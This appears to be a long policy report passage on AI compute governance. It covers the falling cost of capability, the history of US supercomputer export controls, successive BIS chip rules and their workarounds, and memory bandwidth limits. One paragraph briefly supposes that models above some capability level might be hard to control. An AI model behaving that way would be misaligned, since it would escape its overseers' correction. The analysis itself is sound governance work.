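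Release or theft of a model's weights shortens the lag, as when Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. The lag then depends on how long the weights stay private, regardless of what a training run costs.

With long timelines, the relevant C is the cost of transformative AI when it first appears. Suppose the first such system requires a $10 billion training run in 2045. Someone with $10 million could train an equivalent system about 26 years later if only hardware price-performance improved, at 30% a year, or about five years later if algorithms also improved threefold a year. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would probably exclude few serious developers by 2045, but a limit set near that year's frontier could still exclude nearly everyone for a while. Long timelines therefore weaken thresholds fixed in the 2020s much more than controls that governments keep updating.

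### Relative and absolute capability

A lag of a few years might be enough if danger comes mainly from having a better model than everyone else. Much harm from AI would arise in contests, where a capability loses value once the other side has a better one. For example, a criminal who gets last year's best hacking model faces software that defenders have already checked with this year's. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about trading, where a slight speed advantage can be decisive, and about law, where the aim is to defeat an opponent's argument. The leaders also have more compute for inference, so they can run more copies of their models.

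Regulators would then need to watch only the few developers with the most compute, and could raise the threshold as the frontier moves. New dangers should mostly appear at those developers first, which gives everyone else some warning.

This argument depends on the performance effect continuing. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once leaders approach a ceiling, they gain little from cheaper compute, while everyone else keeps catching up. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues, whom Pilz and colleagues cite, thought that most AI applications were still far from a technical ceiling, but that is weak evidence about the 2040s.

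The bigger objection is that some capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, are dangerous no matter who leads. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker predictor.

In such cases the number of people with access matters more than how far they are behind the frontier. Suppose each actor with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then about 1% with ten such actors and about 63% with a thousand. The access effect increases the number of such actors, and the leader's progress does nothing to prevent this.

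Some biological tools never needed scarce amounts of compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor, took about 10²⁰ operations, which would cost roughly $220 on the assumptions used above for the 10²⁶ run. Training a model at the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, would cost about $220,000. If price-performance grows 30% a year, that cost falls to $10,000 in under twelve years.

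Neither argument covers every kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a lead can help protect people because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it before attackers use it. Biology looks much worse for the defender. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of several military technologies, which found that greater investment shifts the balance towards attack in some cases and defence in others. Compute controls on the frontier therefore seem well suited to dangers like cyberattacks, where a lead can be used for defence. Against dangers like biological attacks, they can only delay access, for a period that depends on the gap in budgets.

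### What defenders could do with the lead

With 30% hardware growth and a = 3, a developer spending $220 million is about four years ahead of someone with $1 million, but only about seven months ahead of a state willing to spend $100 million. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the developer use that time to test its model for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. It could also use the model to search widely used software for vulnerabilities and to detect attacks and disinformation. Near a performance ceiling, its larger stock of chips would still let it run more defensive copies of the model than an attacker could.

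Governments could use the same period to control access to the equipment and materials needed to turn a dangerous capability into physical harm. Controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders would make a pathogen harder to produce even if its design were widely available. These measures could remain effective after the lead ends because they do not depend on keeping compute expensive.

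A lead protects people only if someone uses it to build defences, and companies may have little reason to pay for defending others. Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to commission the work. Some of it also needs legal permission, for example to let an AI system act on sensitive networks without human approval, or to check private messages for manipulation. Checking private messages would raise serious privacy objections, and settling them could easily take longer than seven months.

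The prospects are worse if models above some level of performance are hard to control, because the leader could not safely rely on its best model for defence. If it paused development to solve the problem, the access effect would still bring more developers to the same dangerous level. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause might then require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even this would fully control the spread.

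## What happened to export controls on supercomputers?

US export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for the current controls on AI chips. From the 1980s, the United States required licences to export supercomputers to countries that might use them to design weapons. Over about two decades of these controls, computers everywhere got faster and cheaper. Between 1993 and 2002, officials raised the speed above which exporters needed a licence by a factor of nearly a thousand, and soon afterwards the rules restricted very little trade.

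### What the rules measured

Until the mid-1980s the US government controlled nearly every computer sale to a communist country. Personal computers made that impractical, because manufacturers around the world sold millions of them through many dealers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. It kept controls on the fastest machines. Japan had become a strong competitor in these, so the US and Japanese governments had agreed in 1984 to restrict sales jointly. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest computers, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce Department funded. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

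MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is a peak speed that regulators calculated from the hardware instead of timing a real program, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers. An MTOPS rating covered a whole computer, however many processors it had, while TPP, the similar measure in today's chip rules, covers a chip. The highest limit the United States set in MTOPS was 190,000, or 190 billion operations a second, which is about a five-thousandth of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

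MTOPS depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a machine's actual performance could differ by a factor of two from what its rating implied.

### Who needed a licence

In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would accept only 1,500, and the Commerce Department adopted that figure in February 1994. The new limit applied to nearly all destinations, with stricter safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, for riskier ones.

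In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes them as follows:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
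- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers from 2,000.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

Lists of the thresholds often mix these buyers. For example, the thresholds of 2,000 in 1996 and 28,000 in 2000 are comparable only for military buyers in tier 3. The table follows civilian buyers in tier 3, and most of its dates and figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006).

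| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months on average, but the rise was uneven. The limit did not change for three and a half years, and its average doubling time up to August 2000 was about 2.3 years. It then rose almost sevenfold in seventeen months. The limit for military buyers rose faster, from 2,000 to 190,000 over the same six years, or a doubling every eleven months on average, because the August 2000 change put them under the same limit as civilians.

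Faster chips explain only part of the late jump in the limit. In August 2000 officials expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit just above that rating. In January 2002 they matched the limit to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The speed per processor rose by a factor of about 1.8 between those two machines, from 3,250 to 5,900 MTOPS, while the number of processors quadrupled.

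The limits lost most of their remaining force in 2003. In January the government stopped requiring licences for most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, except to countries it accused of supporting terrorism and to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. In December it let companies export computers up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence to every country not under embargo or sanctions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, but licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software bound for China came to only $35 million that fiscal year.

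In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but a 1997 defence law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of that law. The measure of computer performance used in the controls changed in December 2005, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted "adjusted peak performance". This counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in weighted trillions of operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics of such a change complained it would replace one measure of relative speed with another without addressing the underlying problem.

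### The lowest controllable level

Before the 1996 changes, Goodman and colleagues had tried to work out what a control on computers needs in order to make sense. They identified three basic premises:

1. some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers for their solution;
2. countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems;
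3. high-performance computers have features that allow effective control.

A control that fails on either of the first two has no purpose. If the machines cannot be controlled, it has no effect.

To turn this into a number, they looked for a range of speeds in which all three premises held. The bottom is the highest speed at which governments cannot realistically stop computers from spreading. The top is the speed needed by the least demanding important military application that requires more than that. A sensible limit lies between the two, and if the bottom catches up with the top, there is none.

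They set the lower bound by asking how hard each kind of machine would be to track. Small machines that dealers sold in large numbers were hard to track, especially if the basic version was cheap and the owner could upgrade it without the manufacturer's help. A large machine with a few dozen known customers was much easier. The lower bound also allowed up to two years for the market in a new product to mature. Around then, buyers start replacing the model, and the manufacturer may no longer know where the old ones have gone.

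On this reasoning, they put the lowest controllable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also found a group of weapons research applications starting at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at around 10,000. Their forecast therefore implied that the lowest controllable level would pass both starting points by 2000. They conjectured that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable machines or soon would, and they wanted the government to redo the analysis at least once a year.

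In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found many applications that mattered to national security, but few that were also both likely to interest a country of concern and impossible for it to pursue well without a computer that governments could still control.

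GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) strongly criticized the first study, which the administration had used to set the 1996 limits. The auditors found no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The number of units at which a model became hard to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand, and nobody had estimated what tracking would cost. The Stanford team had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although the government had asked it to. The study's principal author answered that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, a level that the study considered far too low to enforce.

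Part of this dispute was over what counted as an "available" computer. GAO's companion report of 1998 asked whether tier 3 countries could buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and found that they could not. The Commerce Department called this a Cold War test that made little sense in open, global markets. The Stanford researchers had worried instead that American machines would leak once there were too many to track. Both sides could be right, since a country with no alternative supplier may still obtain American computers through dealers. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally after the 1996 changes, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and was fined $8.5 million. With AI chips, too, whether China can make its own accelerators is a separate question from whether it can smuggle in Nvidia's.

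### Linking small machines

The limits applied to single computers, and by the late 1990s a buyer could connect many ordinary ones into a cluster. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Even after an increase in August 2000, the limit for tier 3 countries was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective because of clustering, and that none of the alternatives then being studied would solve the problem. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters. One Indian computing centre that the US government had listed as a proliferation risk was already advertising its own cluster design.

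Los Alamos staff also stressed that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Commercial supercomputers came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between disks, networks and archives. Without that software, people had to do this work by hand.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised raising the control threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, partly because it would let countries of concern buy machines they had had difficulty building themselves. The auditors cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a single machine. The State Department, by contrast, held that clustering had made effective control impossible.

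The auditors' positions of 2000 and 2002 are compatible, although they look contradictory. Controls did not stop a capable state from reaching 70,000 MTOPS, but they probably made that computing power harder to use and less reliable, so they still had the weaker effect of adding cost and delay. Nobody seems to have measured the delay, which is a serious gap in the evidence from this precedent.

### Were the increases justified?

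The 1997 defence law required the president to justify each increase in the control limit to Congress, addressing foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly decontrolled computers, and the effect on national security. GAO found the justifications given in 2000 inadequate. The August report mentioned 22 military applications, but a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The report also did not discuss what Russia or China would gain.

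The January 2002 increase was worse in some respects. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would make the 32-processor Itanium server widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Several of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign availability because, according to its officials, industry had made its case informally.

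Few sales were at stake. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Japan sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so the United States had raised its limit alone. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, which suggests that the machines freed from licensing had military value.

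The Commerce Department rejected these criticisms. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but thought the conclusion was still right, and that view had some merit. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop had a peak of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 to 32 of them had a combined peak of 190,000 MTOPS. The administration was wrong about the timing and did little of the analysis that the law required, but the market moved in the direction it had predicted.

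### What carries over to AI chips

By 2004, office computers ran at the speed that had required a licence for export to civilians in China or Russia in 1996. Any fixed limit on AI compute faces the same risk from consumer graphics cards, unless the cards' slower memory and connections hold them back. Goodman and colleagues also noticed that officials tended to postpone reviews until they were under heavy pressure from industry, so the limit stayed the same for years and then jumped. Regulators might avoid some of this by scheduling increases in advance or tying them to measured sales of commodity hardware. They would still have to decide when an increase is dangerous, which the US government never did properly for supercomputers.

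Lobbying succeeded in 2002 even though the controlled market was tiny. AI chip companies have much larger sales at stake, so the pressure on governments is likely to be greater. Nvidia's dominance makes chips easier to control, but it also gives the company an unusually strong reason to fight the rules.

Inspections also went badly. By January 2002, about 700 checks on computers in China were outstanding, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. Some of the backlog was for machines that had become too slow to need controlling. Even a successful visit could confirm only where a computer was, not how its owner used it. Location verification built into chips could reduce the need for visits, but it wouldn't show how the chips were used either.

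### What is different this time

Controls on supercomputers weakened because the machines increasingly consisted of mass-market microprocessors, which officials considered uncontrollable. Supply was still concentrated. GAO's companion report found that American firms dominated the market in 1998, with three Japanese competitors and smaller German and British ones, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. China's and India's own machines were much less capable and relied on American technology. This history gives little support to the argument that AI chips are a better target for controls because they have few suppliers.

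The current rules cover accelerators as well as the computers that contain them, and only a few firms can make advanced accelerators. This is an advantage over the 1990s, but it lasts only while the processors that anyone can buy remain much worse for AI. The gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips therefore matters more than the number of suppliers.

Scale is a clearer difference. The fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 had a peak of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a university could match the 70,000 MTOPS of the largest clusters that GAO described by assembling about twenty of them. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 43,000 H100s, or many more of a weaker chip, and that many chips are far harder to hide than twenty processors.

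AI also differs from many military tasks of the 1990s, which needed a roughly fixed amount of computing. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Once ordinary machines were that fast, limits on faster ones could not prevent similar design work. Faster machines still helped weapons designers run more studies and finish them sooner, but the basic task no longer required them. AI developers continue to gain from larger training runs, so a limit that rises with the frontier can remain useful.

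The old pattern is more relevant to dangers that depend on reaching a fixed level of capability. The Department of Energy concluded in June 1998 that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing, because China already had test data for its simulations. A country building its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers, and by then no export limit could have stopped it from getting them.

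## How have export thresholds for AI chips been revised?

US rules on AI chips, like the earlier MTOPS limits on supercomputers, depend on a peak speed that anyone can calculate from a specification sheet. BIS set the first limit in October 2022 and has revised the rules about once a year since. Several revisions closed loopholes that chip sellers had used. BIS never enforced the most ambitious revision, and in January 2026 it loosened the rules for China.

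### The first limit

The October 2022 rule aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. An AI chip needed a licence only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. The bandwidth condition limited the rule to chips suited to large clusters and excluded gaming cards.

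The exact formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and b is the number of bits in each number it processes. The formula multiplies by two because each step counts as two operations. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, reaches 156 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS probably set both limits with this chip in mind.

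Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had chip-to-chip links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s and reworked its training methods to compensate for the slow links. The rule made extra engineering work for DeepSeek, but it let Chinese developers buy chips with the H100's full arithmetic speed for much of 2023.

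### Density and memory

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. Its stated purpose was to make the 2022 controls more effective and further restrict China's ability to modernise its military. It dropped the condition on interconnect bandwidth, so the A800 and H800 needed a licence because of their arithmetic speed alone.

It also introduced the test of performance density, measured per square millimetre of die. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the limit, for the customer to connect again. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, but its density would still be about 6. The main limits became:

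- a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever the density;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

A second band covered weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, in effect using the thresholds as a design specification. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The thresholds did not cover memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

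In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The limit is 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory package. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets this as an attempt to close potential loopholes. A Chinese company that designs its own accelerators still needs fast memory beside them, so a rule on processors alone would leave it with access to an important foreign input.

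The memory limit applies only to memory sold separately. If the memory is already packaged with a processor, whether the product needs a licence depends on the processor's TPP and density. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that exports of HBM2, an older generation, generally seem to be permitted, while HBM2e and everything newer is restricted. Chinese manufacturers already make HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026, so this control may not stay useful for long.

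### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the chip thresholds but extended licensing worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions buy large clusters. The rule sorted countries into tiers and let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, using a compute threshold that officials could adjust, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

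Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies, as Morrison Foerster describes. The country tiers and the annual allowance were therefore never tested in practice.

A less prominent rule from the same week survived. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Because a contract manufacturer may not know what a finished chip will do, the rule presumes that certain advanced chips are above the limit unless the designer or the packaging company has official approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

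BIS also restricted exports through private instructions to companies. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. In July it said the US government had promised to grant those licences. A company could therefore lose and regain the Chinese market for a chip designed to fit the published limits, even if those limits stayed the same.

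### 2026: the H200 and remote access

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers, on condition that it collected a 25% fee on the sales. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for China and Macau on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4% below the limit.

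BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, but most of the new conditions protect American buyers rather than address what Chinese buyers might do with the chips. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent US laboratory must test samples. Exporters must also describe how the customer will prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

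Two conditions affect how the limit will work as newer chips come out. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a new chip designed to fit the thresholds, as the H20 was. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of the seller's shipments of that chip to US customers, so the quota should stop growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

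The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad set its licence threshold at 12 million TPP, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into 334 Nvidia B200s or 223 B300s. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

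Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products for shoppers, is exempt if the operator reports it. The rule also makes it harder for manufacturers to rebut the presumption about foreign-designed chips, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for Brazil, the four South-East Asian countries and the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities in the Emirates.

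The legal basis for restricting remote access is contested. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill in Congress that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered data centres in which a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and it has asked companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. If a court rejects that view, BIS may need a new law to enforce the control.

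The November rule was still the newest on 3 December, when Gonzalez (2026) reported on it in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the 12 million figure may still change.

### How far behind are the chips that China can buy?

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group divided the TPP of the best Nvidia data-centre chip on sale in the United States, the B300 in each case, by that of the best one Nvidia could export to China. The B300's TPP counts its faster 4-bit arithmetic, so the last column below uses its 8-bit speed instead.

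| Rules | Best exportable chip | Its TPP | Gap in TPP | Gap at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | about 15,800 | 3.54 times | 2.3 times |
| 2023 thresholds | H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 times | 15.2 times |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | about 15,800 | 3.54 times | 2.3 times |

The gap is the same under the 2022 rule and the 2026 policy because the H800 and H200 share the H100's peak arithmetic speed. The H200 is still a better chip than the H800 because it has faster memory and links, neither of which counts towards TPP. The 2026 policy is therefore looser than the 2022 rule on this comparison.

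The 2023 thresholds took effect in November of that year, and the January 2025 framework repeated them. Del Sozzo and colleagues list them under the 2025 framework, which makes the 23.6-fold gap between the B300 and the H20 look like the result of a sudden tightening that year. In November 2023, the best US chip had about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. That ratio rose to 15 with the B200 and 23.6 with the B300, while the thresholds did not change.

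The calculation leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it assumes that no company outside US control sells anything comparable. These assumptions make the gap look larger than it is for a well-connected Chinese company. The 25% fee and the quota work in the opposite direction, because they prevent a Chinese buyer from getting as many H200s as it wants at the American price.

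The performance gap was smaller per dollar. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and offers 2.57 times as much as the H200. A cluster of cheaper chips can make up for some of the difference in speed, but it needs more electricity, space and connections.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They cite British restrictions on textile machinery exports, which failed to stop rival industries from growing in America and continental Europe, and they expect the controls to encourage Chinese alternatives. Huawei's Ascend 910C is already only slightly weaker than the H200. Yet Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. A country can match a rival's chip long before it can match the rival's output, so for now the number of chips the US exports to China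 probably matters more than the speed of the best chip it allows.

### Gaming cards above the limit

The first US limit did not cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released the same month, because the card had no fast links to other chips. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 165 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 165 × 16, or about 5,300. That put the card above the threshold for data-centre chips when BIS dropped the condition on links in 2023.

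BIS exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Above 4,800, an exporter can send such a chip to China after notifying BIS, which may then require a licence. In December 2023, Nvidia introduced a modified RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The same thing happened with the next generation. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. In China, Nvidia sold an RTX 5090 D with a TPP of about 4,750, which had reduced AI speed but otherwise much the same capabilities. In August 2025 it released another Chinese version with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth.

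Only the most expensive gaming cards have crossed the 4,800 TPP limit so far, but cheaper ones are approaching it. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by about 28% a year between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090, but by only 11% a year after the RTX 4090. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card that launched at $549, has a TPP of just under 2,000. If mid-range cards improve by 11% to 28% a year, they will reach the limit between about 2028 and 2033. Exporters would then have to notify the US government about ordinary gaming computers.

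Raising the TPP limit enough to exempt the RTX 5090 would also exempt the A100, which the 2022 rule seems to have targeted. TPP alone therefore cannot separate the gaming card from a chip much better suited to large clusters. A limit of 10,000 would exempt every current gaming card while still covering the H100, but the gap between gaming cards and restricted accelerators will close if gaming cards keep improving and the limit stays the same. At 28% growth a year from 2025, the top gaming card would match the H100's TPP in about three and a half years.

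The exemption for cards not marketed for data centres avoids part of the problem because it relies on the seller's intentions rather than on a number. A buyer can still install gaming cards in a server, though memory and connections are the main limits on their usefulness there.

### Alternatives to a fixed limit

BIS has revised its rules periodically. In 2023 the Commerce Department expected to update them at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This lets officials respond to each workaround, but only after companies have had time to sell it. Companies had about a year to sell the A800 and H800, and almost a year and a half to sell the H20 before the April 2025 instruction. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby. WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the government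 over the November rule, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. If controls need twenty such revisions to last until the 2040s, each will require a favorable political decision.

A **limit tied to the frontier** would rise automatically, so officials would not need to renegotiate it. For example, the US could let exporters sell China any chip with up to 28% of the TPP of the best US chip, which is the H200's ratio to the B300. Nvidia's 16-bit speed has grown by 62% a year, so a buyer at that limit would be about 2.6 years behind. The limit would not capture gaming cards unless they improved faster than data-centre chips.

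This would preserve a lead but do nothing about dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, since at 62% growth the permitted chip would be about eleven times as fast after five years. Sellers could also inflate the 28% limit from about 10,000 to about 15,800 by counting the B300's 4-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed. Chinese buyers could then buy chips about one and a half times as fast, even in formats where the B300's own speed is unchanged.

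An **aggregate limit** counts the total computing power that a customer or data centre can use, as the November 2026 rule does. One gaming card barely counts towards such a limit, and splitting a large chip into smaller ones doesn't avoid it. A data centre would need about 1,800 RTX 5090s to reach 12 million TPP. Enforcing the limit requires knowing who uses the chips and how many they use. Location checks built into chips would provide some of this information, but not the customer's identity.

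The November rule counts computing power per data centre, or per group of linked data centres, rather than per customer. Judging by summaries of the rule, one Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of several unrelated operators without crossing the threshold at any of them. Ten small Chinese companies in the same building could cross it together, although none of them could train a leading model. Counting per customer would match the risk more closely, but operators or governments would have to share their customer records.

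An aggregate limit is still a fixed number, so it also becomes outdated, only more slowly. A rack of 72 B300s has about 3.9 million TPP. If speed per chip keeps growing 62% a year, a 72-chip rack will pass 12 million TPP in early 2028, and a single accelerator around 2037. At 30% growth, the single accelerator would take until about 2046.

A **limit lowered over time** is the only one of the four meant to hold capability constant. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to about 49,000 after five years, which is less than one B300. A limit of 4,800 per chip would have to fall to about 530 in two years, below Nvidia's cheapest current gaming cards. Lowering the limit would not affect chips that exporters had already delivered. The approach could work for a few years if governments set the first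 limit well above the performance of consumer hardware. After that, they would have to license personal computers, which the US government stopped doing in 1985.

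## Does memory bandwidth keep consumer hardware behind data centres?

The best gaming cards already exceed the arithmetic limit in the US chip rules, but fast arithmetic is little use for AI if the chip's memory cannot keep up. Data-centre accelerators have much more memory than gaming cards, and their memory is several times as fast. This gap matters more for running models than for training them, and it affects how soon someone could run a dangerous model at home.

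### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights. A large model's weights do not fit in the small, very fast memory on the chip itself, so the chip has to fetch them from the memory beside it for every token. According to *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and chips together, this repeated fetching leaves much of an accelerator's arithmetic hardware idle.

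The chip also reads a context cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. For a single user on a single chip, the speed limit is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where the bytes read are the active weights plus the cache.

By contrast, Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic usually limits the speed of processing a prompt, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together in one pass through the weights. Training works in a similar way. The falling price of arithmetic is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of training a model, but a poor guide to the cost of generating text for one person.

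### The same model on two chips

Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes for each parameter, or weight, stored at 4 bits plus some overhead. If a model has 32 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, the chip reads about 17.3 gigabytes per token. A full cache for an 8,000-token conversation adds about 7.1 gigabytes.

The RTX 5090 gaming card reads its GDDR memory at 1,792 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. AMD's MI355X, a data-centre accelerator from 2025, reads its HBM at 8,000 gigabytes a second, according to Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean. The table applies the formula to both.

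| | RTX 5090 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
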